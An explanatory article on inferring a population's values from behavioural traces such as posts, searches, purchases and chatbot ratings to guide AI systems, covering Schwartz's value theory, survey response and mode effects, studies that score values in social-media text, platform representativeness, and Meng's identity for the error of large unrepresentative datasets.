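# Inferring a population's values from behavioural traces to guide AI systems

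## What does it mean to infer a population's values from behaviour, and why do it for AI?

A behavioural trace is a record of something a person did for another purpose. People leave traces when they post, tap a like button, type a search, pay for groceries or press thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, and a company stores the record. Inferring a population's values from traces means working out the general aims behind these acts, then generalising from the people in the records to the rest of the population.

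When an AI system's millions of users disagree about what matters, its developer needs some basis for deciding how the system should answer. One obvious basis is an estimate of what the population itself values. Social scientists have made such estimates with questionnaires for decades. But questionnaires are slow and expensive, and fewer people answer them than used to, whereas behavioural traces already exist.

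### Values, attitudes and preferences

Values are lasting, general aims, such as security, freedom or care for others, that people use to judge particular choices. An attitude is a view for or against a specific thing. A preference is narrower still, a liking for one option over another.

A man who thinks that looking after nature is among the most important things in life holds a value. If he also thinks the council's new cycle lane is a waste of money, that is an attitude. If he says, when asked, that he would rather get to work by bus than by car, that is a stated preference. If he then takes the car, an economist would call that his revealed preference, meaning what we take a person to want because they chose it. His attitude and his choice may both be consistent with his value, since the lane may follow a useless route and the first bus may leave after his shift begins. But an analyst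 with only his car's location log would probably conclude that he doesn't care about nature.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. If a person buys bundle *a* at prices *p* when bundle *b* would have cost no more (*p·b ≤ p·a*), the purchase reveals a preference for *a* over *b*. The weak axiom of revealed preference adds a consistency test, which requires that the person never pick *b* when *a* is also affordable, as long as their tastes stay the same. The analyst has to know what *b* was, but a purchase log seldom lists what the buyer considered and turned down. Even a perfect ranking covers only bundles, so getting from "car over bus" to "comfort over nature" takes a further step that the theory does not supply.

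### Schwartz's ten values

For the general aims themselves, the most used scheme is that of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, sets it out in a text that dates from the early 2000s and that he wrote to persuade the European Social Survey to adopt his questions. Values in his sense are goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. He derives ten of them from what bodies need, what social interaction requires and what groups need to survive:

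- **Openness to change:** self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge).
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement (success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources). Hedonism, or pleasure for oneself, sits between this group and openness.
- **Conservation:** security, conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others) and tradition.
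- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. He reports finding this structure in samples from 67 countries, though most of the samples consisted of students or schoolteachers.

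The circle matters for anyone reading traces because a single act usually bears on several values at once. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while conflicting somewhat with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. We can't tell from an attendance record which of the first four motivated someone to go. Schwartz thinks it hazardous to infer values even from opinions. A person who names free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant, but could be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. He advises researchers who still want to infer values this way to ask many questions across many areas of life and look for consistency. Traces have an advantage here, because a year of searches and purchases covers more areas of life than an interviewer could. The traces should span a whole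 year because, as Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values*, people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

### What the records were for

*TED-On*, a framework for errors in this kind of research (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), counts as traces both the content users make and the logs of what they do with other people's content. Purchases and users' reactions to chatbots can be counted too.

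| Trace | What the person was doing | Why the company kept a record |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Talking to friends, followers or strangers | To show the post to other people |
| Likes | Greeting, agreeing, sometimes bookmarking | To show a count and choose what to display next |
| Searches | Looking for a fact, a page or a shop | To return results, improve them and sell advertising |
| Purchases | Getting something at a price they could pay | Billing, delivery and stock control |
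| Chatbot reactions | Marking one reply as good or bad | To find faults and, often, to train later versions |

None of the traces in the middle column is an answer to a question about values. Chatbot reactions come closest, since the developer added the reaction button to collect opinions, but each opinion is about a single reply.

### Three steps from acts to a group estimate

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into identification, estimation and aggregation. Its example is an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, where citizens argue about proposals and vote on them. One of the citizens is called Amber, and the details of her case below, and the numbers, are invented.

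Identification means finding which values matter in this setting. Liscio and colleagues consider lists like Schwartz's too generic for most practical decisions, so the organisers need a shorter, more specific list. Suppose they settle on freedom and safety.

Estimation means working out how much each person cares about each value. Suppose Amber votes to let cafés stay open, and the software scores this as a vote for freedom. If she has also written that she is afraid her staff will lose their jobs, the score is wrong, and neither of the listed values fits her. Liscio and colleagues therefore want to use people's stated reasons along with their actions.

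Aggregation combines the individual estimates into one for the group. In a simple example, each person's weight on safety is scored from 0 to 1, with the rest going to freedom. Four participants score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and a fifth, Amber, scores 0.1. A utilitarian rule minimises the total distance to all five scores, which gives 0.8. An egalitarian rule minimises the distance to the person furthest away, which gives 0.5. The group therefore favours safety heavily under one rule and weighs the two values equally under the other, and choosing between the rules is an ethical decision that has little to do with data. The 0.5 also describes none of the five, and Liscio and colleagues suggest computing several consensuses where people fall into clusters. The egalitarian figure is easier to manipulate too. If Amber exaggerates her preference for freedom and scores 0, it drops to 0.45, while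 the utilitarian figure stays at 0.8.

When Amber's estimate is far from the group's, the error could come from any of the three steps: a missing value, a misread vote or a bad rule for combining people's values. She can't tell which from the final number alone.

Schwartz's definition of a value requires that it hold across situations. But Liscio and colleagues stress that priorities shift with context, and that someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. If Liscio and colleagues are right, and the pandemic example is hard to dispute, then priorities estimated from shopping may not carry over to how a chatbot should talk about medicine.

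### Asking people, and what goes wrong

Surveys ask people about their values directly. Schwartz's questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two ("It is important to him to be rich") and asks "How much like you is this person?", with six possible answers. Some respondents rate nearly everything highly, so one common correction subtracts each person's average over all the items from each of their ratings. The corrected scores show how important each value is relative to the person's other values, which is what Schwartz's theory is about.

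The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Interviewers, who mostly visit people at home, ask questions such as how important family, work, politics and religion are in the respondent's life. A national sample must represent at least 95% of the country's population, according to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*. The Indonesian team's sample for the current wave has 2,306 people, including 1,370 women and 928 men, so even home visits can leave an imbalance to correct. In the United States, the General Social Survey has tracked opinion since 1972, and the Pew Research Center questions a standing panel of randomly recruited adults. Both mainly cover attitudes and behaviour, so analysts have to infer the values.

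Fewer people now take part in surveys. NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the General Social Survey, lists response rates of 75.6% in 1975, 82.4% in 1993 and 61.3% in 2016. *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) gives a rate of 44.6% for the main sample in 2024. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a 92% response rate among existing panel members for an August 2026 survey. However, only 12% of people had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited then agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%.

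A low response rate biases an estimate only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in the values being measured. Pew therefore weights its respondents to match the population on age, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and volunteering (presumably because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys). This weighting cannot correct for differences in values between respondents and nonrespondents who match on all of these characteristics.

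Respondents also know that someone is studying them, and may give answers that make them look good. This could be less of a problem for values than it sounds. Schwartz cites evidence, though from only two countries (Finland and Israel), that people's tendency to present themselves well was unrelated to how important they said their values were.

Survey results also depend on how people are asked. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the General Social Survey randomly offered some households a web questionnaire first and others an interview. Among people who answered in the mode they were first offered, 30% of the response estimates differed significantly between the two groups, some by more than ten percentage points. After the survey followed up non-respondents in the other mode, fewer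 than 4% of the estimates differed significantly. Part of the initial gap arose because the web group had more white, married and college-educated people. NORC has kept the survey's question wording fixed for decades so that trends stay comparable, but it warns in *What's New in 2024* that changes since 2021 may partly reflect new methods.

The best example of the effect of wording comes from a four-item test by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. It sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. Schwartz reports that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high, so a test meant to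 measure deep values was partly measuring the state of the economy.

### The case for traces

Behavioural traces cost little to use because platforms have already paid to collect them. They are also more current than surveys. The World Values Survey runs about every five years, whereas Sen and colleagues note that traces record reactions to events such as natural disasters almost immediately, while surveys can only measure them afterwards.

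Behavioural traces can also cover more people than surveys do. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the World Values Survey's total at about 450,000 respondents in over four decades. Size matters most for small groups. Pew's August survey had only 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, so its margin of error for them was 7.5 percentage points. A platform popular with young people would have data on many more of them. Traces can also include people whom surveys lose, because many of those who drop out between Pew's first letter and its final questionnaire still own a phone and a bank card.

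The last advantage of traces is that they record what people do. Liscio and colleagues say that direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real life. The man who said "bus" and took the car is an example. Anyone planning how many parking spaces to build should rely on what he did over what he said, but his driving is a less reliable guide to whether he cares about nature.

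### Whether the measure fits the thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Researchers check whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether it avoids mainly tracking something else (discriminant validity).

Schwartz gave Israeli students both of his values questionnaires, an older one that uses abstract value words and a newer one that uses portraits, and correlated the results. The correlation was 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity, even though the same psychologist wrote both questionnaires and based them on the same theory. A correlation of 0.5 between a questionnaire and scores computed from people's likes would therefore be respectable, and a promise of 0.9 would need strong justification.

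Sen and colleagues borrow a distinction from survey research to classify errors. Measurement errors arise when an indicator doesn't quite capture the idea it is meant to measure. Representation errors arise when the people in the data differ from the population of interest. The paper's running example is presidential approval. A pollster asks whether people approve of the way the president is handling the job. A researcher with Twitter data might instead count friendly tweets about the president, but a kind tweet about the president's family tells us little about whether the writer approves of the president's work, so the measure is flawed before any data are collected. The platform adds further measurement error when a character limit, or a like button with no dislike button, changes what people express. It also adds representation error, because many voters have no account.

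Even the choice of a search term can produce both. A researcher who collects every search containing "Trump" also gets searches about Melania Trump and trump cards, and misses searches for "the president". If younger people tend to use a nickname, the keyword also leaves out many of them.

### How an AI developer could use the result

Developers can use data about people's behaviour to guide AI systems in four main ways. Fine-tuning takes a model that has finished its main training and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that its outputs come to resemble them; researchers have tried this with advertising data. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict a score for an AI system's output, such as how likely a user is to press thumbs-up. The developer then trains the system to produce outputs that score well. Feed ranking orders posts or videos by how the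 viewer will probably react to each. In evaluation, the developer asks the system questions and compares its answers with the estimate of what the population values, without changing the system.

A bad estimate of a population's values does more damage in a reward model than in an evaluation. In an evaluation, it produces a misleading grade, which someone can recheck with better data. In a reward model, training pushes the system towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that scores highly only because the estimate is wrong.

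## Can a person's values be read from what they post?

Posts seem the most promising trace of a person's values, because people sometimes write about what matters to them. To score posts for values, researchers have used word lists, classifiers trained on labelled examples and, more recently, general-purpose language models. Most have taken their labels from Schwartz's theory of basic values.

### From text to a score

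A word list is the simplest of these tools. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, had experts assign thousands of candidate words to Schwartz's ten values, then kept the 1,068 that tended to appear alongside other words for the same value in real texts. Software counts how often an author uses each value's words and subtracts the rate for value words in general. The reasoning is that people mention what they care about, favourably or not, so "safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security. But somebody who complains that nothing dangerous ever happens in their town also scores for security, even though they may want more excitement.

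To train a classifier, people label a few thousand texts by hand, and a program learns which wording goes with which label. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes two such classifiers. A relevance model estimates how strongly a sentence expresses a value, and a stance model estimates whether the sentence is for or against it. Under the annotation guidelines, "I never went to church" expresses tradition, with a negative stance. Without the stance model, lapsed and devout churchgoers would get similar scores for tradition.

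A researcher can use a language model to label the values in each post by writing definitions of those values into the prompt. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) worked with about 7.5 million public posts from VKontakte, a Russian social network. They filtered out spam and impersonal posts, selected those relevant to values or politics, had a language model label examples, and used a classifier for the rest. In a companion paper, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), they found that different language models interpret the values in the same posts differently. A company that switches models could therefore mistake the change in labels for a change in its users' values. Milkova and Rudnev also found that revising the prompt after studying the errors brought the labels closer to those of experts.

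### Readers disagree about the same post

Other readers might not agree with the experts. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people agree on which values a post expresses. The researchers recruited 281 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and collected the posts in their feeds through a browser extension. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, screened out incomprehensible and explicit posts and helped to find examples of the rarer values. A panel of 1,079 Americans then rated 5,211 of the posts. After some training and a short test, each panellist rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. Panellists scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 narrower values in a later version of Schwartz's scheme.

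Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings order the 19 values. The correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| What they compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another reader's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 0.165 |
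| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

For the adjustment in the last row, each reader rated 25 more items, chosen because people in a pilot study had disagreed about them. A statistical model used these answers to predict how that reader would rate other posts.

The correlations are low partly because most values are absent from most posts. If one reader sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are missing. Comparing the rows with each other is therefore safer than reading any of them as a score out of one. On the rating scale itself, a single reader was on average 1.1 points away from the other readers' average, and the fine-tuned model was 0.76 points away from the readers' average. *Value Alignment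 of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a study of re-ranking feeds by values, reports a similar advantage for its own language-model labeller on 4,503 of the same posts. A good labeller thus predicts the average reader better than a randomly chosen person does, but this is a modest achievement, because a single person's ratings include their quirks and a model trained on averages learns to leave quirks out.

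Even careful readers can disagree about which values a post expresses. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Its readers all saw concern for equality in it and none saw tradition, but they were split on humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at others, which seems a reasonable reading. Readers' own values also affected what they saw. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

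The value found in a post thus depends partly on who reads it. If ambitious people see more achievement in what others write, a company that hires ambitious labellers will overestimate how ambitious the public is. Averaging over more labellers helps only if the labellers as a group resemble the people whose reading matters, and someone has to decide who those people are.

### Do the scores match the writers' own answers?

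Epstein and colleagues measured what readers see, but did not ask the posts' writers what they value. To check a score against the writer's values, researchers need text and a values questionnaire from the same person. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had both for about 1,300 Facebook users and for 767 people who had written essays for an earlier study. For seven of the ten values, the dictionary scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.1 to 0.4. By comparison, Schwartz's two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.44 to 0.67 on the values quoted earlier.

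Ponizovskiy and colleagues also review older attempts that used general word-counting software. Word counts accounted for 14–18% of the variation in questionnaire scores among 799 Reddit users and 13–21% among 567 Facebook users, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.36 to 0.46. A study of 256 Twitter users found almost no relationship.

The dictionary scores were also rather unstable. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, corrected scores from the two years correlated at 0.32 on average, and at only 0.16 for power. The posts were typically eight months apart, and values are supposed to last longer than that. If we treat the instability as measurement error, a score that correlates at 0.32 with itself cannot be expected to correlate above √0.32, or about 0.57, even with a perfect measure of the same value.

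### Is the questionnaire the weaker measure?

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is at fault. *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) calls self-report questionnaires "inadequate for painting an accurate picture of individual mental life" and argues that people's language better predicts what they do. If this is right, the results above are evidence of a problem with surveys rather than with text.

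Boyd and colleagues' first study had 767 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their life, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also filled in Schwartz's older questionnaire. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 value themes, such as faith and honesty, and 27 behaviour themes, such as chores and gaming. The questionnaire scores were linked to six of the behaviour themes, and the themes from the values essays to 14.

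The second study applied the value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. Again, the language scores were linked to far more of the topics people wrote about than the questionnaire scores were, but only 1,260 of the users had taken the questionnaire.

The links are weak. Boyd and colleagues counted any link that accounted for at least 1% of the variation, which is a correlation of 0.1 or more. There were also more chances to find a link using language, because it was sorted into 16 value themes while the questionnaire measured ten values. But that can't explain much of the gap, since with 767 people, chance alone would produce only two or three links this strong across all the pairings of a value theme with a behaviour theme.

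A more serious problem is that the "behaviour" is also text. A person who often writes about church will probably mention it in both essays, so two word counts from the same writer tend to correlate more strongly than a word count and a questionnaire. In the Facebook study, the same status updates supplied both the values and the behaviours. Boyd and colleagues removed words that appeared in both lists, but this doesn't separate the measures. People use "God" and "Bible", which belong to a value theme, in the same posts as "Jesus" and "worship", which belong to a behaviour theme. Some of the other "behaviours", such as severe weather, are hardly behaviours at all.

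Ponizovskiy and colleagues, including Boyd himself, later wrote that, unsurprisingly, themes drawn from the texts fit those texts better than Schwartz's categories did. But the original study also asked participants fixed questions about their recent behaviour, and the answers closely matched their essays, so the essays were probably a fair account of the week. A proper comparison would need evidence of behaviour that neither measure had recorded, such as bank records of donations or attendance lists.

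The first study gives a reason to put open questions in surveys, but it doesn't show that posts can replace them. Its essays were written in reply to "what are your values?", so they are stated preferences, not text written for another purpose. Boyd and colleagues conclude that asking people what matters to them is more informative than giving them a fixed list, since some would answer "be a good mother" and no item on the list quite matches that.

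Questionnaires are still an imperfect measure of values. *Value Portrait* (2025), a study of how to assess the values of language models, treats people's questionnaire scores as their true values, while acknowledging that people may lack insight into their own values. It argues that behaviour is no better a measure, because people don't always act on their values and may be doing what others expect.

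### The same people on Twitter and in a survey

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, tried an easier task than finding values. They asked whether a reader can tell from a tweet if its author is for or against Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns or COVID-19 vaccines. They drew on a large American survey that ran repeatedly in 2020 and early 2021, in which 14% of respondents had given a Twitter handle. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets from 1,129 of these respondents as pro, anti or neutral. Two of them read each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. They then compared the labels with the respondents' survey answers, leaving out tweets on which either reader had no confidence.

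The comparison uses two standard measures. Recall is the share of people who said in the survey that they were pro-vaccine whom readers also labelled pro-vaccine. Precision is the share of people labelled pro-vaccine by readers who had said in the survey that they were.

Readers almost always correctly labelled opponents of Trump, supporters of masks and vaccines, and people on both sides of the lockdown question. They almost never recognised people who were neutral in the survey as neutral (recall was close to zero on all four targets). That is a large omission, because 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines, slightly more than were in favour.

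Excluding neutral people, precision was above 90% for the pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown labels, but only about 75% for anti-Trump and about 70% for pro-mask and pro-vaccine. The researchers had deliberately sampled people from each camp, so precision on the pro-vaccine label would be higher in a population with few vaccine opponents. Still, most of the errors made people look more liberal in their tweets than in their survey answers. Reading more tweets from each person would reduce the random errors but wouldn't remove this lean.

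Joseph and colleagues identify three causes of the mismatch:

- **Timing.** Most of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and people sent them months after many of the survey answers. Some who had told the survey they were very unlikely to have the vaccine had since changed their minds.
- **Different things measured.** About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, mostly from exhausted parents. Many of these parents supported lockdowns as a health policy, so a reader who took their complaints for opposition would have been wrong.
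- **Errors by readers and respondents.** Some people had retweeted friends who were selling homemade masks, and readers had to guess from this what they thought of wearing one. Respondents, for their part, may express different views in a survey and on Twitter.

The time between a tweet and a survey answer can't fully explain why they disagree. When the same person took the survey twice, with the same gap in time, their two answers agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did.

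### Why people post what they don't think

Joseph and colleagues suggest that norms on Twitter, where users lean left, may affect which opinions people are willing to post. In the stronger form of this, which the economist Timur Kuran named *preference falsification* in 1987, people misrepresent what they want because they feel public pressure. This adds misleading posts to the data, whereas self-censorship, or keeping quiet, leaves honest ones out. A secret ballot avoids the pressure because nobody can punish a vote they can't see, and an anonymous questionnaire gives some of the same protection.

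In Kuran's theory, each person has a threshold, the amount of visible support they need before they will say what they think. Suppose five people all privately want a reform. The first will speak up regardless, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first person speaks, the second joins in, and soon all five are publicly in favour. But if the first person instead waits for someone else to speak, nobody says anything. An analyst of their posts would find unanimous support in one case and none in the other, although all five privately want the reform in both. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many people who had wanted it.

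The results from Twitter are consistent with preference falsification, but they don't prove it. Some Trump voters may have posted insincerely, and others may have changed their minds after the riot at the Capitol.

People also adapt their posts to their audience when they aren't hiding anything. A woman may write sincerely about her promotion on LinkedIn and her children on Facebook. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that the arrangement of values in text differed somewhat from Schwartz's circle, and that the differences varied between Facebook, blogs and fiction. They suggest that the purpose of a text and its intended readers explain this. A person's score for achievement may therefore depend on which site the analyst had access to.

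### What newer language models can do

Most of the comparisons with questionnaires used word counts or older classifiers. Newer language models use context much better, so the old correlations may understate how well values can now be inferred from posts. No one seems to have tested current models yet on public posts whose writers also answered questionnaires.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a person's values can be read from their posts, though it used private chats. In 2025, 20 people in their twenties chatted casually with a chatbot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also answered Schwartz's newer 57-item values questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the questionnaire as that person. Its answers matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point, on the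 six-point scale, 63.6% of the time.

A program that picked answers at random would come within one point between a third and half of the time. Yun and colleagues also report a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.01 for independent thought to 0.48 for humility and averaged about 0.25 over the 19 values. The overall rank correlation between the model's scores and people's own was higher, at about 0.58. Part of that correlation probably comes from priorities that most people share, because a model that ranks kindness above power for everybody will often be right without any information about the person.

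A model reading posts would be just as likely to make some of these mistakes. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. Another rated being wealthy 5, but the model also gave that 2 because it treated his cheap but good kebab lunch as a matter of principle. People have more reasons to keep quiet in public, so treating silence as indifference is a bigger problem there.

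Some participants came to doubt their own answers. The man with the low score for national security began to agree with the model's explanation as he read it. Yun and colleagues regard this as a warning about how persuasive a fluent explanation can be. They also showed each participant two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 chose the questionnaire's chart as the more accurate. One of the five who preferred the model's chart said she had probably misread some of the questions.

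## How wrong can a very large but unrepresentative dataset be?

Even if analysts interpreted every post correctly, and never mistook a tired parent's complaint for opposition to lockdowns, their estimate of what the public values could still be badly wrong, because the people who post differ from the public. Some people aren't on the platform, and those who are post in very unequal amounts.

### Who is on a platform, and who posts there

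Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they use. Researchers have relied heavily on posts from X, but only 18% use it, compared with about 37% who use TikTok.

| Group | Use X | Use TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 23% | 31% |
| Women | 14% | 43% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 65% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 11% |
| High school or less | 14% | 43% |
| College graduates | 22% | 28% |
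| Republicans and leaners | 20% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 19% | 42% |

The users of X and TikTok skew in opposite directions on sex and education. A company that switched from X to TikTok data might think the public's values had changed when only the mix of users had changed. Both platforms miss most people over 65.

Posting is much more unequal than membership, though Pew Research Center's newest figures on it are about three years old. Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, matched survey answers to the accounts of 869 adult users. Only 52% had ever posted a video, and 40% had posted one publicly. The most active quarter of users produced 98% of the public videos. Pew also found in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, that 20% of the site's American adult users wrote 98% of the tweets. Of these heavy users, 61% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

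This matters because heavy posters probably don't have typical views on politics. According to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*, published in 2021, users with relatively moderate views were more reluctant to post about political and social issues, in both parties. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* that this distorts people's sense of what is normal, because a vocal minority with unusually extreme views writes much of what everyone reads. Readers take those views for the general opinion, and an analyst who counts posts makes the same mistake.

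A few heavy posters can make a minority view look like the majority view. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 hold view A. Ten people write 90 of the group's 100 posts, in equal shares, and eight of them hold A, so 72 of these posts favour A. The other 90 people, 32 of whom hold A, write the remaining ten posts in proportion to their views, which adds about 3.6 posts for A. About 76% of the posts therefore favour A, although only 40% of the people hold it.

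Counting each poster once only partly helps. If the last ten posts came from ten different people, there are 20 posters, and about 11.6 of them, or 58%, hold A. That is still 18 points too high, because 80 people posted nothing. The problem would remain even if all 100 people had accounts. Sen and colleagues warn that some records, such as page views and single purchases, can't always be linked to an account, in which case an analyst can't count each person once.

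### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows exactly how the error depends on who is in the data. It gives every member of the population two numbers. The first is 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 if not, so its average is *f*, the share of the population in the data. The second is the person's answer, say 1 if they hold view A and 0 if they don't, so its average is the true level of support for A.

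Multiplying each person's two numbers gives 1 only for people who are in the data and hold A. The dataset's estimate of support is the average of these products divided by *f*.

If being in the data had nothing to do with the answer, the average product would equal *f* times the true support, and the estimate would be exactly right. The gap between those two quantities is the covariance, so the error equals the covariance divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and a yes-or-no number with average *f* has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1−*f*)). Dividing that by *f* leaves √((1−*f*)/*f*). So:

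**error = correlation between being in the data and the answer × √((1−*f*)/*f*) × standard deviation of the answer**

This equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people got into the data, as long as their recorded answers are true. The correlation measures selection error, the middle term measures how much of the population is missing, and the standard deviation measures how much people differ.

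Suppose a platform records a tenth of the population, a question splits people 50/50, and the correlation is 0.05, which most social scientists would dismiss as tiny. The middle term is √(0.9/0.1), or 3, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the platform shows 57.5% support when the truth is 50%. In a country of 200 million, the platform would record 20 million people, but a random sample of about 44 would typically be just as accurate. The usual formula for the margin of error would give about 0.02 percentage points for a sample of 20 million.

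It takes very little selection to produce a correlation of 0.05. In this example, 11.5% of supporters are in the data, against 8.5% of opponents. The same correlation does less damage as coverage grows:

| Share of population in the data | Share of supporters / opponents in the data | Error (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% / 0.5% | 24.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 7.5 | 44 |
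| 50% | 52.5% / 47.5% | 2.5 | 400 |
| 80% | 82% / 78% | 1.25 | 1,600 |

A big dataset can be good, but the share of the population it covers matters more than its size. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% of it and has a 60% response rate. He would trust the records more if similar selection affects both, but he would be less confident in that choice if the records covered only 50%.

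Meng's real example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. He guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the answers of those 2.3 million people would be worth about 400 random respondents, with a margin of error of about five points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger biased dataset makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

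The correlation can't be calculated from the dataset alone, because the variable that records whether someone is included equals 1 for everyone in it. Meng could calculate it only because an election later gave the true answer.

### Vaccination surveys with a known answer

Researchers could also check survey estimates of vaccination against a known answer. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's count with three online surveys.

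The largest of the three surveys, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, invited Facebook users and got about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May it overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was 4.2 points too high. Ipsos drew its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

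The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 points too high. In April the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official figure fell within the small poll's margin of error in 10 of its 11 waves. But two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure, so a small survey isn't necessarily accurate.

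These surveys asked people directly about vaccination, so nobody had to infer anything from their behaviour. The same arithmetic applies to behavioural traces, because "being in the data" can also mean having an account, making a purchase or writing a post. If anything, traces should usually give worse estimates, since the Facebook survey at least invited a random sample of users, weighted the responses and counted each response as one person.

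Meng's identity also has a version for data in which some people count more than others. An analyst who counts posts in effect weights people by how much they post. The middle term becomes √((1−*f*+*CV*²)/*f*), where *CV* is the standard deviation of the weights among people in the data, divided by the average weight. In the example with 100 people, a fifth of the population posts and *CV* is 0.8, so the term is about 2.7. The correlation between a person's number of posts and holding A is 0.27, and the standard deviation of the answer is 0.49. Multiplying the three gives an error of 36 points, which is the gap between 40% and 76%.

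### Levels and changes

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* that they built it to detect changes and compare places, not to measure levels. They say that a steady bias does little harm to such comparisons. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did, but only about ten to match its accuracy on the national rate.

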